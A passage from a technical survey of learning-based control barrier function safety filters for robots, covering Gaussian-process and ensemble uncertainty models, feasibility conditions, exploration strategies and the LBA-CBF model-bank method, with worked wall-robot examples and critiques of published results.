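A GP can supply the same kind of margin from data. Give $b$ and each entry of $a$ its own independent GP prior, with kernels $k_0, k_1, \dots, k_m$ for $m$ commands. The covariance between the errors at two state–command pairs is then

$$k_c\big((x,u),(x',u')\big) = k_0(x,x') + \sum_{j=1}^m u_j\,k_j(x,x')\,u'_j .$$

Castañeda and colleagues call this the affine dot product kernel. They introduced it for a stabilising controller, then applied it to barrier filters in 2021. Each label contains only the sum $b + a^\top u$, but the kernel lets the regression separate $b$ from $a^\top u$ if the commands vary.

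With $y = (1, u)$, the prediction has the form

$$\mu(x,u) = m(x)^\top y, \qquad \sigma^2(x,u) = y^\top C(x)\,y .$$

The mean is affine in the command and the variance is quadratic. The top left entry of $C$ is the variance of the drift error, and the lower right block, $C_a$, describes the uncertainty in the input gain. Since $\sqrt{y^\top C y}$ is the length of the vector $C^{1/2}y$, the filter's condition is again a cone constraint:

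$$\beta\sqrt{y^\top C\,y} \ \le\ w^\top u + v ,$$

with the GP's mean now supplying $\hat a$ and $\hat b$. A kernel chosen without regard to how the command enters would generally lose this form, and with it the convex program.

Take the robot at the wall with $h = 0$. The estimated push is 0.5 m/s towards the wall, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The estimated gain is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the wheels may respond 30% more or less strongly than expected. If the two errors are independent, the condition is

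$$u - 0.5 \ \ge\ \beta\sqrt{0.01 + 0.09\,u^2} .$$

For $\beta = 2$, squaring both sides gives $0.64u^2 - u + 0.21 \ge 0$, with roots 0.25 and 1.3125. The smaller root does not satisfy the original inequality, because $u - 0.5$ is negative there. The robot must therefore drive away from the wall at 1.3125 m/s or more. It would need at least 0.5 m/s without uncertainty, and at least 0.7 m/s if the push were uncertain but the gain were known.

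| Multiplier $\beta$ | Smallest safe command |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m/s |
| 1 | 0.74 m/s |
| 2 | 1.31 m/s |
| 3 | 5.10 m/s |
| 3.3 | 50 m/s |
| 4 | none |

The multiplier's limit is $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$. At that value, the confidence range for the gain reaches zero, so the wheels might not respond at all. Above it, the range includes negative gains, so the wheels might turn the wrong way, and a stronger command would then make matters worse.

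### When a safe command exists

In the 2021 work, Castañeda and colleagues turned this limit into a test for any number of commands. Let $\lambda_\dagger$ be the smallest eigenvalue of

$$F = \beta^2 C_a - w\,w^\top .$$

If $\lambda_\dagger < 0$, the filter has a solution. A negative eigenvalue means that some unit direction $e$ satisfies

$$|w^\top e| \ >\ \beta\sqrt{e^\top C_a\,e} ,$$

so along $e$ the command's estimated effect on $\dot h$ grows faster than the uncertainty about it. A large enough command along $e$, with the sign that raises $h$, then meets the condition whatever the drift. The filter can compute this one number before it tries to solve the program.

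If $\lambda_\dagger > 0$, the program may still have solutions, but only where the robot has enough room. Their full theorem says that in this case a solution exists exactly when both

$$\begin{bmatrix} v & w^\top\end{bmatrix} C^{-1}\begin{bmatrix} v\\ w\end{bmatrix} \ge \beta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v - w^\top F^{-1}\big(\beta^2 c - v\,w\big) \ge 0 ,$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the drift error and the gain errors. (The borderline case $\lambda_\dagger = 0$ has its own version of the second condition.)

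The wall robot with $\beta = 4$ has $\lambda_\dagger = 16 \times 0.09 - 1 = 0.44$. If the estimates are the same at every distance and the decay rate is 2 per second, then $v = 2h - 0.5$, and the two conditions reduce to $v \ge 0.22$, or $h \ge 0.36$ m. At 0.5 m from the wall, the filter accepts any command from 0.09 m/s towards the wall to 2.36 m/s away from it. It rejects 3 m/s away because the response to such a strong command is too uncertain. At 0.36 m it accepts only 0.50 m/s away from the wall, and any closer it has no solution. The robot can end up closer than 0.36 m if the push is stronger than estimated.

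The designer can also use the test to work out what the data must contain. The data only need to show how the robot responds to commands in one direction that raises $h$, not to every command. Castañeda and colleagues suggest that this may be less demanding than persistency of excitation, the classical requirement that the data exercise a system in every direction. They leave precise conditions on the data to future work.

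Ordinary driving often doesn't provide even that one direction. Suppose the push and the gain both start with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the robot has approached the wall at 0.4 m/s so often that its response to that command is certain. For any other command, the remaining standard deviation is $0.28\,|u + 0.4|$. The gain's standard deviation has fallen only from 0.30 to 0.28, because a weak motor and a strong push can produce the same response to that one command. One measurement while reversing at 0.5 m/s, with the usual label noise of 0.07 m/s, reduces the gain's standard deviation to 0.075. If the estimated gain stays at 1, this raises the largest usable multiplier from 3.6 to 13.

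In the 2021 cruise-control simulation, the first data came from a run in which the nominal filter let the car break the safety limit. Each later run used the GP filter and stopped as soon as the program had no solution. With a 95% error bound, these stops always came before the car became unsafe. The new data enlarged the region where a solution existed, until a run completed. A simulation can be restarted after such a stop, but a real car moving at 20 m/s still needs a command when the program has no solution.

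### Measuring the response before it matters

A year later, Castañeda and colleagues moved the data collection into the run itself. Their algorithm checks $\lambda_\dagger$ at every step against a threshold slightly below zero:

1. If $\lambda_\dagger$ is below the threshold, the robot follows the filter's command.
2. If $\lambda_\dagger$ has risen to the threshold, the robot applies a test command along the direction $e$, with the sign that raises $h$, and adds the measured response to the GP's data.
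3. At fixed intervals, the robot also records an ordinary measurement, which improves performance.

When the test begins, $\lambda_\dagger$ is still negative, so a strong enough test command itself satisfies the barrier condition. As long as the error bound holds, the test reduces performance but not safety.

One measurement is enough to push $\lambda_\dagger$ back down if the test command is strong. The sensor noise stays the same while the response grows with the command, so the uncertainty along $e$ tends to zero as the command grows. Reversing at 2 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s would have reduced the wall robot's gain uncertainty to 0.03 instead of 0.075. From this Castañeda and colleagues prove recursive feasibility, meaning that $\lambda_\dagger$ stays negative and the filter never runs out of solutions. Their main theorem follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot stays in the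 safe set for as long as its equations of motion have a unique solution under the switching controller. (They prove that this time is positive, but give no lower bound on it.)

The theorem rests on several assumptions, some of them strong. The run must begin with $\lambda_\dagger < 0$, so even with "no prior data" the method needs a nominal model good enough to identify one safe direction. The estimated effect $w$ must never vanish during the run, and a new measurement must not cancel the estimated effect along $e$. Both conditions depend on data the algorithm has yet to collect, so the designer cannot check them in advance. The proof also lets the test command be as large as necessary, although the GP error bound covers only commands within a bounded set.

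The test was again a cruise-control simulation. The car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s, and tried to reach 24 m/s while keeping a gap of at least 1.8 seconds.

| Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nominal filter | breaks the limit |
| GP filter, measurements only at fixed intervals | no solution once the gap matters, breaks the limit |
| Full algorithm, no prior data | safe, with several test brakings |
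| Full algorithm, informative prior data | safe, no test braking needed |

The second row shows why the kind of data matters. That car kept learning throughout the run, but its commands were all aimed at the target speed, so it had little information about braking when it needed to brake. The third car gets this information by braking occasionally while the road ahead is still clear, which passengers would notice. The evidence comes from one scenario with two state variables and one command. The method has not yet been tested on a machine with several commands, where its eigenvalue test is most useful.

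### Exploring after the filter has failed

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, drop the requirement that the robot always has a known safe direction. Their robot explores only when the filter has no strictly feasible command left. The GP gives a lower and an upper bound on $\dot h$ for every command,

$$\text{mean} - \beta\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{mean} + \beta\sigma .$$

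The filter requires the lower bound to satisfy the usual condition with a small extra margin $\epsilon/2$. If no allowed command meets this requirement, the robot spends a short time $\Delta t$ applying the command with the highest upper bound, measures the response and updates the GP. Bandit algorithms choose trials in the same optimistic way.

The wall example shows why optimism can help. Take $\beta = 4$ and $h = 0$ again, now with a top speed of 1 m/s, and ignore the extra margin. The command with the best lower bound moves the robot away from the wall at 0.50 m/s, and the one with the best upper bound moves it away at full speed. One measurement at full speed reduces the uncertainty for that command from 0.32 to 0.07 m/s. If the estimates stay the same, the filter then has a solution, since $4 \times 0.07 < 0.5$. A measurement at 0.50 m/s leaves an uncertainty of 0.14 m/s, and the filter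 still has no solution, since $4 \times 0.14 > 0.5$.

This example includes a correct guess about which way the wheels turn. Capone and colleagues also allow a model without that information, and then the upper bound is as high for driving towards the wall at full speed as for driving away from it. They argue that the optimistic command should be acceptable because it is the safest one if the uncertainty turns out in the robot's favour. That is little reassurance when the first test is equally likely to move the robot towards the wall or away from it. The robot is protected because the test is brief.

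Their theorem assumes that in every state some allowed command meets the barrier condition with $\epsilon$ to spare, and that the designer knows bounds on the robot's speed and on the RKHS norms of its dynamics. The robot must also start far enough inside the safe set that $\alpha(h) \ge \epsilon$.

When the robot explores, the best command's true $\dot h$ exceeds the filter's requirement by at least $\epsilon/2$, so the chosen command's upper bound does too. Its lower bound fails the requirement. For the wall robot, the gap between the bounds therefore satisfies

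$$2\beta\sigma \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{2} ,$$

which means that every exploratory measurement takes place where the model is still uncertain. A GP can encounter such uncertainty only a limited number of times, $N_{\max}$, before the measurements remove it. The robot stays safe if it can collect that many measurements before it crosses the last strip in front of the boundary, where $\alpha(h) \le \epsilon/2$. This requires

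$$\Delta t \ <\ \frac{\epsilon}{2\,L\,N_{\max}} ,$$

where $L$ bounds how fast $\alpha(h)$ can change. (The published theorem has the inequality the other way round, but its proof needs a short sampling time.)

For the wall robot with a decay rate of 2 per second, a top speed of 1.3 m/s and $\epsilon = 0.2$ m/s, the strip is 5 cm wide and the robot can cross it in 0.038 s. If $N_{\max}$ is 1,000, the robot needs a measurement every 38 microseconds. A rate computed from two readings of the 5 mm range sensor taken that close together would have an error of about 180 m/s, so the method needs a sensor that measures rates directly.

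The two main simulations use a sampling time of 10 microseconds. In one, a car based on the 2021 cruise-control model starts with ten measurements, used only to fit the kernel's parameters. Its filter has no solution for much of the first six seconds, but the car stays safe and needs no more exploration afterwards. In the other, a quadrotor flies near the ground, and its filter works again after about two seconds. The quadrotor's thrust limit is 15,000 in units where gravity is 9.81, so it hardly restricts the flight.

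Capone and colleagues then repeated both tasks from 100 starting points at several sampling rates. At low rates some runs failed, but optimistic exploration failed less often than random commands, which supports the choice of command. The failures also mean that the guarantee depends on hardware speed. The 2022 theorem has the same problem, but it is less apparent because the theorem treats each measurement as instantaneous.

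| | Episodes (2021) | Triggered measurements (2022) | Bandit exploration (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the robot gathers data | during runs that stop at the first failure | just before the safe direction becomes too uncertain | after the filter has lost its last solution |
| Whether the test command meets the barrier condition | not in the first run | yes, if the error bound holds | not guaranteed |
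| What the designer must have at the start | a place where a breach does no harm | one safe direction | a spare margin $\epsilon$ and very fast sensing |
| Commands | unlimited | unlimited | limited |

On a real robot, the triggered method looks preferable wherever a rough model gives the sign of the response, as it does for brakes. The bandit method is for robots where even the sign is unknown, but its sampling requirement makes it hard to use on them for now.

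### Limited commands and slack variables

When the robot's commands are limited, $\lambda_\dagger < 0$ no longer guarantees a solution, because the commands that satisfy the filter's constraint may all exceed the limits. At the wall with $\beta = 2$, the robot needs a speed of 1.31 m/s. If its top speed is 1 m/s, the filter has no solution within 6.6 cm of the wall, and the largest multiplier for which it has a solution at the wall falls from 3.33 to 1.58.

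More data may not give the filter a solution. The $\beta = 2$ bound allows for a robot whose wheels deliver 43% of the commanded speed while a push of 0.56 m/s acts on it. Even at full reverse, this robot drifts into the wall at 0.13 m/s, so no filter could keep it safe. If measurements show that the real robot performs better than this, the bound tightens and the filter has a solution again. Capone and colleagues use the spare margin $\epsilon$ to exclude the unsolvable case by assumption.

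A common way to keep a program solvable is to add a slack variable $d \ge 0$, which relaxes a constraint but adds a penalty to the objective. Both versions of the filter by Castañeda and colleagues include one, but only in a second constraint that drives the car towards its target speed. The barrier condition stays hard, so the filter lets the car deviate from its target speed when speed and safety conflict, and it fails explicitly when no safe command exists.

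Slack in the barrier condition hides that failure. The filter then guarantees only

$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\gamma h - d ,$$

and the argument from input-to-state safety bounds the depth of a violation by $d_{\max}/\gamma$, provided that $d$ has a ceiling $d_{\max}$. For the wall robot with a top speed of 1 m/s it has none. The required slack is 0.13 m/s at the wall and 0.33 m/s at 10 cm past it, and it keeps growing with depth. Lowering $\beta$ until a command passes, as Kumar and colleagues did on the Segway, amounts to the same thing, because the reduction in the margin acts as slack.

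Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, propose using infeasibility as a warning instead. When their program has no solution, a person can take over or supply more training data. This works if the warning comes early enough for the person to act. A filter that fails 6.6 cm from the wall may not leave enough time.

### Relative degree two

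The feasibility results above apply only when the command appears in $\dot h$ (relative degree one), and Castañeda and colleagues leave higher relative degree to future work. Dhiman and colleagues extend the cone constraint to higher relative degree but do not guarantee that a solution exists. They take the Bayesian view, so at relative degree one $\beta$ is the normal quantile for the chosen probability.

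At relative degree two the filter has to constrain

$$\ddot h = \nabla\big(\nabla h^\top f\big)^\top\big(f + g\,u\big) .$$

The unknown drift $f$ appears both inside and outside the gradient. A product of two normal variables is not normal, so the usual quantile no longer applies. The mean of the condition is still affine in the command and its variance is still quadratic, and Dhiman and colleagues derive formulas for both. They then use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance, to replace the normal quantile with $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the required probability.

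| Required probability | Normal quantile | Cantelli factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 31.6 |

A larger factor makes infeasibility much more likely. With 30% uncertainty in the input gain, the factor must stay below 3.33 for the filter to have a solution regardless of the drift. This allows a probability of up to 99.96% under a normal distribution, but only 91.7% under Cantelli's inequality. To reach 99% with Cantelli, the designer would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 10%.

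Many robots can avoid this penalty. For the torque-controlled robot at the wall, $\dot h = v$ holds by definition if the sensors give the true velocity. The gradient is then known, so $\ddot h$ is linear in the unknown terms and the normal quantile applies again. Dhiman and colleagues don't use this knowledge in their pendulum simulation. Their controller starts with a prior mean of zero for the whole dynamics, including the equation that makes angular velocity the rate of change of the angle.

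Learning the whole dynamics also takes more computation than learning a scalar error. Dhiman and colleagues treat $f$ and $g$ as one random matrix whose covariance factors into a part for the rows and a part for the columns. With $N$ measurements of $n$ state variables, training takes time proportional to $N^3$. A GP with unrestricted covariance between the entries takes time proportional to $N^3n^3$, which is 64 times as much for the four variables of a Segway. On the pendulum, the factored model was much faster than the unrestricted one and about as accurate. Beyond relative degree two, they give no closed formulas for the mean and variance and suggest estimating both by random sampling.

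## Neural-network ensembles and banks of candidate models

A GP filter slows down as its data accumulate, whereas a neural network's prediction time does not depend on how much data it was trained on. But a single network does not indicate where its predictions are likely to be wrong. Designers therefore train several networks on the same data and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A bank of candidate models also contains several models, but the designer specifies them in advance and the controller uses recent measurements to select among them.

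### Noise and disagreement

In a probabilistic ensemble, each network $i$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $s_i^2$. For the scalar error in $\dot h$, with labels $z$, training minimises the sum over all samples of

$$\ln s_i^2 + \frac{(z-\mu_i)^2}{s_i^2} .$$

Where the labels scatter, a network lowers this sum by predicting a larger variance, so $s_i^2$ becomes an estimate of the noise. More data make the estimate more accurate but do not reduce the noise. Because the networks start from different random weights, their means can differ where data are scarce, but they move closer together where data are plentiful.

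Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, compute the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For a single output and $E$ networks, their formulas reduce to

$$\bar s^2 = \Big(\frac1E\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar s^2\,\frac1E\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{s_i^2}, \qquad \hat s^2 = \frac1E\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

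$\bar s^2$ is the noise, $\bar\mu$ the combined prediction and $\hat s^2$ the disagreement. The ratio

$$G = \frac{\bar s^2}{\bar s^2+\hat s^2}$$

is close to 1 where the members agree and falls towards 0 where they don't.

Suppose three networks predict pushes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 m/s towards the wall, each with a noise level of 0.07 m/s. The combined prediction is 0.10 m/s, the disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.041 m/s, and $G = 0.0049/0.0066 \approx 0.75$. If the noise level were 0.14 m/s, the same disagreement would give $G \approx 0.92$. A high ratio therefore means only that the disagreement is small compared with the noise, and the prediction can still be inaccurate.

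The networks also cannot separate the sources of noise in the labels. Gusts move the robot, so the filter needs a margin for the scatter they cause, but the range sensor adds scatter to the labels without moving the robot.

### Two ways to use the members in a filter

The designer can treat the disagreement like a GP's standard deviation and subtract $\beta\hat s$ from the predicted $\dot h$. The other option is to impose one barrier constraint per member. If network $i$ predicts the error as $b_i(x) + a_i(x)^\top u$, the filter enforces

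$$\nabla h^\top(\hat f+\hat g u) + b_i + a_i^\top u \ \ge\ -\gamma h \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,E .$$

Each constraint is linear in the command, so the filter remains a quadratic program even when the members disagree about the input gain. Because a weighted average of inequalities that hold also holds, the constraints cover every weighted average of the members, but not dynamics outside that range.

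Let the true push in the example be 0.30 m/s. The worst member predicts 0.15, so the filter enforces $u \ge -2h + 0.15$. When the request keeps pressing forward, the true motion is

$$\dot h = -2h + 0.15 - 0.30 = -2h - 0.15 ,$$

and the robot settles 0.075 m past the limit.

| Filter | Allowance for the push | Where the robot settles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the members | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m past |
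| One constraint per member | 0.15 m/s | 0.075 m past |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 0.18 m/s | 0.06 m past |
| Mean plus 5 standard deviations | 0.30 m/s | on the limit |

A multiplier of 5 works here only because the members' predictions happen to differ by the right amount. If all three predicted 0.10 m/s, the disagreement would be zero, so no multiplier would help, and the robot would settle 0.10 m past the limit with $G = 1$.

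The members can easily share an error like this, because they learn from the same data. If the designer collected the data before the floor changed, every network learns the dynamics on the old floor. If the labels average the speed over too long an interval, every network learns the same bias. Adding networks fixes neither problem. A GP has the same two weaknesses, but its standard deviation returns to the prior value far from the data, whereas nothing in an ensemble's training forces its members to disagree there.

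### Avoiding places where the members disagree

Frauenknecht and colleagues use the ratio $G$ as a constraint in a predictive filter, which plans a sequence of commands at each step instead of checking a barrier condition for a single command. The filter computes ellipsoids around the planned path, meant to contain every state the noise could produce. Every ellipsoid must stay within the safety limits, and the last one must lie in a set where a known controller can keep the robot. The plan must also stay where $G$ exceeds a threshold, so the robot avoids regions where the model has too little data.

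They prove that the ellipsoids contain all reachable states. The proof needs known limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise can vary. It also assumes that wherever $G$ exceeds the threshold, the estimated noise is at least as large as the true noise and the combined prediction has no bias. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that the absence of bias typically holds if the networks are large enough. Larger networks do not remove the bias when the data come from a different floor, so the theorem's assumptions exclude the shared error in the wall example.

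In tests on a simulated cart with a balancing pole, all 100,000 paths stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids. The five networks had been trained on 30,000 runs, and the filter was given the true noise bound and smoothness constants.

The learning experiments, however, use a simplified filter without the guarantee. It omits the allowance for linearisation error, checks $G$ only along the central path and may relax its constraints at a penalty. If it finds no plan, the robot follows the last good one, and once that runs out it executes the unfiltered command. In tests on a simulated pendulum, the cart and a 12-state drone, with eight training runs each, the algorithm committed fewer violations with this filter than with an earlier ensemble filter that lacked the $G$ constraint, and it learned the tasks about as well as an unfiltered algorithm. The reduction in violations was larger for the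 cart and the drone. For the drone, though, the ellipsoids covered only 40% of the predicted distribution, so the theorem explains little of the reduction. Frauenknecht and colleagues name the slow convergence of the optimisation as a main limitation, and they have not yet run the filter on hardware.

### Choosing decay rates with an ensemble

An ensemble can also evaluate the barrier condition. Low decay rates in this condition slow the robot down, while high ones may require more braking than its motors can deliver. In *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024) let the robot change these rates as it drives. Their ensemble takes the robot's state, its surroundings and a candidate set of rates, and predicts how risky and how fast the next stretch would be with those rates.

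Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that is 1 m from a wall, moving toward it at 2 m per time step, and able to change its speed by 1 m per step. They call rates of 0.1 per step valid in this state and rates of 0.5 invalid, but the robot will be 1 m beyond the wall after the next step whatever it does. Although the low rates satisfy the final barrier condition, the intermediate function $h_1$ is already negative, so the guarantee does not apply. In a follow-up, the 2026 revision of *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, the same three researchers explicitly check the intermediate functions before passing a candidate to the networks.

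The robot tests the remaining candidates in two ways. It first discards any candidate for which the three networks' predicted distributions differ by more than a threshold, which Kim and colleagues set on held-out simulated runs. It then computes the average risk over the worst 5% of outcomes under each network's prediction, and keeps the candidate only if all three values are below the limit. For a normal distribution, this average is the mean risk plus 2.06 standard deviations. Among the candidates that pass both tests, the robot applies the one with the fastest predicted progress.

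The table gives the share of 100 simulated runs that ended in a collision or without a solution, and the average time to the goal in successful runs.

| Decay rates | Unicycle | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, cautious | 0%, 31.1 s | 1%, 29.2 s | 0%, 24.6 s |
| Fixed, aggressive | 39%, 10.3 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s |
| Ensemble, nearest-obstacle input | 11%, 23.9 s | 11%, 16.2 s | 2%, 17.0 s |
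| Ensemble, all observed obstacles | 0%, 10.8 s | 0%, 16.8 s | 0%, 15.1 s |

In a further test with moving obstacles, the full version failed once in 100 runs and aggressive fixed rates failed 84 times.

The two ensemble rows use the same number of networks, training labels and uncertainty tests. They differ only in how the networks receive the obstacles, but failures on the unicycle fall from 11% in one row to 0% in the other. A plausible explanation is that all three networks can make the same error when an obstacle is missing from their input. They can then agree that a dangerous setting is safe, so the disagreement test accepts it.

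Kim and colleagues show that a new run drawn from the same distribution as the held-out runs stays below the disagreement threshold throughout with probability at least 95%. This limits false alarms, but not how often a dangerous candidate passes. They also show that an accepted candidate meets the barrier condition over the predicted stretch with probability at least 95% under every network's predictions. This second probability can be wrong if the networks share an error, so the evidence for safety is the failure rate in simulation. Zero failures in 100 runs are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 3%. The networks also learn from simulated runs and do not estimate the real robot's model error, so a wrong simulator would bias all of them in the same way.

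### A bank of candidate models

An ensemble trained on past data can't adapt when a robot picks up a load or drives onto ice. *LBA-CBF* (look-back adaptive control barrier function; AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such abrupt changes with a bank of physical models that have different parameters, such as wind force or payload.

At every control step, each candidate $j$ predicts the current state from the previous measured state and command. The filter computes its squared error $e^j$, weighted so that quantities in different units count comparably, and adds up the errors of the last $W$ steps:

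$$\mathcal E_k^j = \sum_{i=k-W+1}^{k} e_i^j .$$

The filter keeps every candidate whose total is within a tolerance $\eta$ of the smallest total and enforces one barrier constraint for each. It keeps only the best fit if $\eta$ is zero, and if $\eta$ is very large, it keeps the whole bank and becomes a worst-case filter. Updating a total takes one addition and one subtraction, and a processor can handle the candidates in parallel because they don't depend on each other. Since the filter only needs each candidate's prediction, the parameters may enter the dynamics nonlinearly and may change the input gain.

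Suppose the robot at the wall has four candidate models, which assume pushes of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m/s towards the wall. The robot measures its position without noise every 0.1 s and compares the candidates over the last three steps. The floor is level at first, then suddenly slopes, producing a push of 0.3 m/s. The table lists each candidate's total squared error in mm².

| Measurements since the change | 0 | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s | Tolerance that keeps the true model |
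|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 900 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 900 | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,200 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

With zero tolerance, the filter moves from one candidate to the next and reaches the true one after three steps. If the robot was standing at the limit when the floor changed, it goes about 4.5 cm past the limit and then returns. The three-network ensemble, with one constraint per member, would have left the robot 7.5 cm past the limit permanently.

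A longer window averages out more sensor noise but keeps old measurements in the total for longer. A larger tolerance protects the robot sooner but reduces the space it can use. With a tolerance of 1,200 mm², the filter retains the true model from the first measurement after the change, but on a level floor it also retains the model with a push of 0.2 m/s and stops the robot 10 cm short.

### The theorem and its assumptions

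The safety theorem rests on a short argument. Write $H^j(u)$ for the amount by which command $u$ meets the barrier condition according to candidate $j$, and $H^{\text{true}}(u)$ for the actual amount. Suppose the filter has retained a candidate $s$ that is no more optimistic than the truth, so that $H^s(u) \le H^{\text{true}}(u)$ for every allowed command. The filter enforces $H^s(u^*) \ge 0$ for the command $u^*$ it sends, and therefore

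$$H^{\text{true}}(u^*) \ \ge\ H^s(u^*) \ \ge\ 0 .$$

If this holds at every step and the filter always has a solution, the robot never leaves the safe set.

The true parameters need not be in the bank. At the wall, any candidate with a push of at least 0.3 m/s will do. The requirement is stricter when the input gain is uncertain. Suppose the wheels deliver 80% of the commanded speed, with a top speed of 1 m/s, and the push is 0.3 m/s. A candidate with perfect wheels is then no more optimistic than the truth for all commands only if its push is at least 0.5 m/s. A push of 0.4 would be too optimistic for any command above 0.5 m/s away from the wall. (The proof uses the inequality only at the command the filter sends, so it asks for more than it needs.)

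AL-Sunni and colleagues also prove that a sufficient tolerance exists, but the filter can't compute it because it has no way to identify which candidate is pessimistic enough. They choose the tolerance by experiment, and only the value that keeps the entire bank is certain to suffice. In the first row of the table, the floor has just changed and every measurement still describes the old floor, so only a tolerance of 2,700 mm² retains the true model, and that tolerance keeps all four candidates. The theorem therefore covers an abrupt change for the worse only if the filter was already cautious enough for the new conditions.

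At relative degree two or higher, the change must also not make an intermediate barrier function negative. A torque-controlled robot can violate this assumption when its wheels suddenly start to slip, because its true velocity towards the wall jumps before the motors can respond.

### Twenty-six flights through five gates

The main test simulates a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. It descends through five gates, each 0.84 m wide and offset from the one before. The requested commands aim straight at the goal, so only the filter steers it around the obstacles. A sideways wind reverses without warning three times on the way down, and an unknown payload adds 30% to the mass.

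The bank has 11,341 candidates, which differ in wind, drag and payload. Its grid includes winds up to 4.7 times the true wind, but none of the true values for sideways wind, drag or payload. The window is five steps, or 0.1 s.

Three competing filters estimate an unknown force on the vehicle during flight: a robust adaptive filter, an $\mathcal L_1$ adaptive filter and the disturbance observer of Wang and Xu. The vehicle flew with each filter from the same 26 random starting points. The last column gives the sum of squared corrections to the requested command, averaged over 13 starts from which every filter succeeded, excluding filters that never succeeded from any start.

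| Filter | Safe | Safe and reached the goal | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true parameters | 100% | 100% | 47.2 |
| LBA-CBF, zero tolerance | 100% | 100% | 42.6 |
| LBA-CBF, largest tolerance tested | 100% | 100% | 31.6 |
| Robust adaptive | 88% | 88% | 395.2 |
| $\mathcal L_1$ adaptive | 69% | 62% | 61.1 |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% | 73.4 |
| Worst-case robust | 100% | 0% | n/a |
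| Fixed nominal model | 46% | 0% | n/a |

The robust filter was safe because the quadrotor climbed out of the arena within 0.35 s and stayed out. The filter tightens only the condition on total thrust, which in level flight can lift the vehicle but not move it sideways, so the quadrotor could apparently escape only by climbing. This result is little evidence about robust filters in general. LBA-CBF with the full bank would have been a fairer comparison, but the tolerances in the test retained only tens of candidates.

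The gap to the robust adaptive filter comes from three starts. If the two filters were equally reliable, all three would favour LBA-CBF by chance one time in eight. The gap to the disturbance observer comes from ten starts and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Larger tolerances made LBA-CBF more cautious, raising the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 cm to 26.7 cm across the original and altered courses combined.

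AL-Sunni and colleagues report that every collision of the adaptive filters occurred after the filter had no solution near an obstacle and the software sent the unfiltered command, which headed straight for the goal. The collisions therefore depend on this fallback as well as on the estimators. Braking or repeating the last feasible command might have prevented some of them. The comparison shows that LBA-CBF avoided such failures on this course, but not how many collisions the competitors would have had with a better fallback.

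The competing methods ran out of solutions because they model the whole error as an added force, while the payload also changes the input gain. With 30% more mass, a given thrust produces 23% less acceleration than the nominal model predicts, and the error grows with the thrust the filter commands to avoid an obstacle. The bank includes the payload as a parameter, so its predictions account for this effect.

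Slow adaptation seems a less likely cause. The observer and the $\mathcal L_1$ filter smooth their estimates at a bandwidth of 33 per second. A first-order filter with that bandwidth absorbs about 96% of a sudden change in 0.1 s, the length of LBA-CBF's window. The test of bank size also supports this, though not conclusively, because it measured prediction error rather than collisions. Adding the payload to the bank reduced its prediction error, while adding further parameters made little difference for windows of five steps or more.

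An experiment that removed the payload from the bank, or let the competing methods account for it, would separate the two explanations. The second option looks feasible because dividing the equations of motion by the mass makes them linear in $1/m$, wind over mass and drag over mass. An adaptive filter that allows for an uncertain input gain could in principle estimate all three. AL-Sunni and colleagues describe the simulation as a comparison of complete designs, and it supports LBA-CBF as a complete design. It doesn't show that ranking candidates works better than estimating parameters continuously.

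### Flights and laps on hardware

The hardware trials compare LBA-CBF only with the same controller using a fixed model, and all use zero tolerance. With zero tolerance, the theorem applies only if the best-fitting candidate is no more optimistic than the truth. When the true value lies between two grid points, the nearest candidate can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A fine grid keeps any resulting violation small but doesn't rule it out.

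On the Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadrotor, the bank held 250,000 candidates for the horizontal force and the window was three steps. A motion-capture system measured the position.

- When a fan pushed the hovering vehicle towards an obstacle, the fixed-model filter let it crash after about 8 s. With LBA-CBF it hovered for more than twice as long, and $h$ never went below zero.
- In eight flights past the obstacle in the same kind of wind, LBA-CBF kept $h$ non-negative every time. The fixed-model filter let it go negative in six of eight.
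- With a weight swinging below on a rope, LBA-CBF kept the vehicle safe, and the team then cut the rope in flight to test an abrupt change. They did not repeat this with the fixed model, which had already broken the limit with the weight attached.

The F1TENTH, a small autonomous race car, used a bank of 10,000 tyre models inside a predictive controller with barrier constraints. The models differed in tyre stiffness and friction, which affect the tyre forces nonlinearly. With LBA-CBF, the car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres and five on rubber tyres. With the fixed model, it left the track and crashed on both.

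The crash on rubber tyres is surprising because the team had identified the fixed model on rubber tyres. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a poor starting model rather than from adapting to a change of tyres.

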